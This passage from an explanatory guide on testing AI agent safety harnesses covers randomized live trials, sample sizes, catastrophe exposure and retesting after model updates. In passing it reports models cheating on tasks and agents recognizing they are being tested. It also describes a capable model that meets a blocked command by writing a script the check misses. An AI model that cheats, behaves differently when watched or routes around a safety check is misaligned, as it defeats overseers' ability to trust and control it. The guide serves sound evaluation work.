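The most direct way to test B in live use is to give it to randomly chosen users and keep the rest on A. If B goes to volunteers or the company's own staff instead, a lower failure rate may only mean that they use the agent more carefully.

The team should assign whole organisations or users to A or B, rather than individual runs. Otherwise, an agent under B might work on files that an agent under A had damaged, and users would see the agent behave differently from one task to the next. Under the intention-to-treat principle, someone who switches off B's check still counts in B's group. The team labels a random sample of runs from both groups.

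This kind of trial measures the real mix of tasks, how people respond to the check, and failures nobody thought to write into a scenario. Because the runs are real, it also largely avoids the problem of the agent recognizing that it is being tested. It suits common failures. Suppose the live failure rates are 4.8% under A and 5.8% under B. Detecting that difference 80% of the time takes about 7,900 independent runs per harness. If each user does 20 runs and a user's results correlate at 0.05, the number rises to about 15,400. With 10,000 live runs a month, half under each harness, the trial would take about three months.

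Giving B only a tenth of the runs would limit exposure by reducing the runs needed under B from about 15,400 to 9,100, but would lengthen the trial to nine months. The team might start with 1% of users and with tasks that are easy to undo, keep backups, and expand only if B passes a check for harm at each step.

A trial like this is a bad way to measure catastrophes. Detecting the fivefold increase in the earlier example takes 29,000 runs per harness, and the team should expect about 15 catastrophes under B in those runs, each affecting a real customer. Even the smaller trial of 15,400 runs would produce about eight. Stopping at the first catastrophe limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Restricting the trial to tasks that are easy to undo protects users, but then the trial can't measure the risk in the tasks it leaves out.

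A release to 1% of users may also fail to show how attackers will respond to the harness, because they may not notice it or may not bother to study it until everyone has it. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the full release.

### When a new model requires a new test

A result may not hold for a new version of the model, even if the harness stays the same. The line that cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to attempts to get round their refusals, and had to adjust them before release. Infobae also reports OpenAI's warning that a test environment which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so teams may need to update their scenarios too.

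As in the original test, both harnesses have to run on the same model. If B's failure rate falls from 5% to 3% with the new model, the check may still have stopped helping, because A might now fail in 2% of runs. Both harnesses also have to be rerun if the test software changes. OpenAI notes that METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, re-evaluated models after it expanded its tasks and moved to new software.

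How much to retest with a new model depends on how the harness change works. A rule that removes the agent's permission to write to a database should hold for any model, so the team mainly needs to confirm that the rule still applies and that the new model can't find another route. A prompt that asks the agent to be careful depends entirely on how the model responds to it, so the full comparison needs to be repeated. B's check is somewhere in between. It will block the same commands from any model, but a more capable model may respond to a blocked command by writing a script that the check doesn't catch.

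A team that can't repeat the full test for every small update could run a fixed subset under both harnesses, and run the full test only when there is a new model generation or the subset's results clearly change. The subset will detect only large changes. With 20 of the 60 families, the standard error is again about 2.9 points, so the team could easily miss the loss of B's entire three-point benefit.
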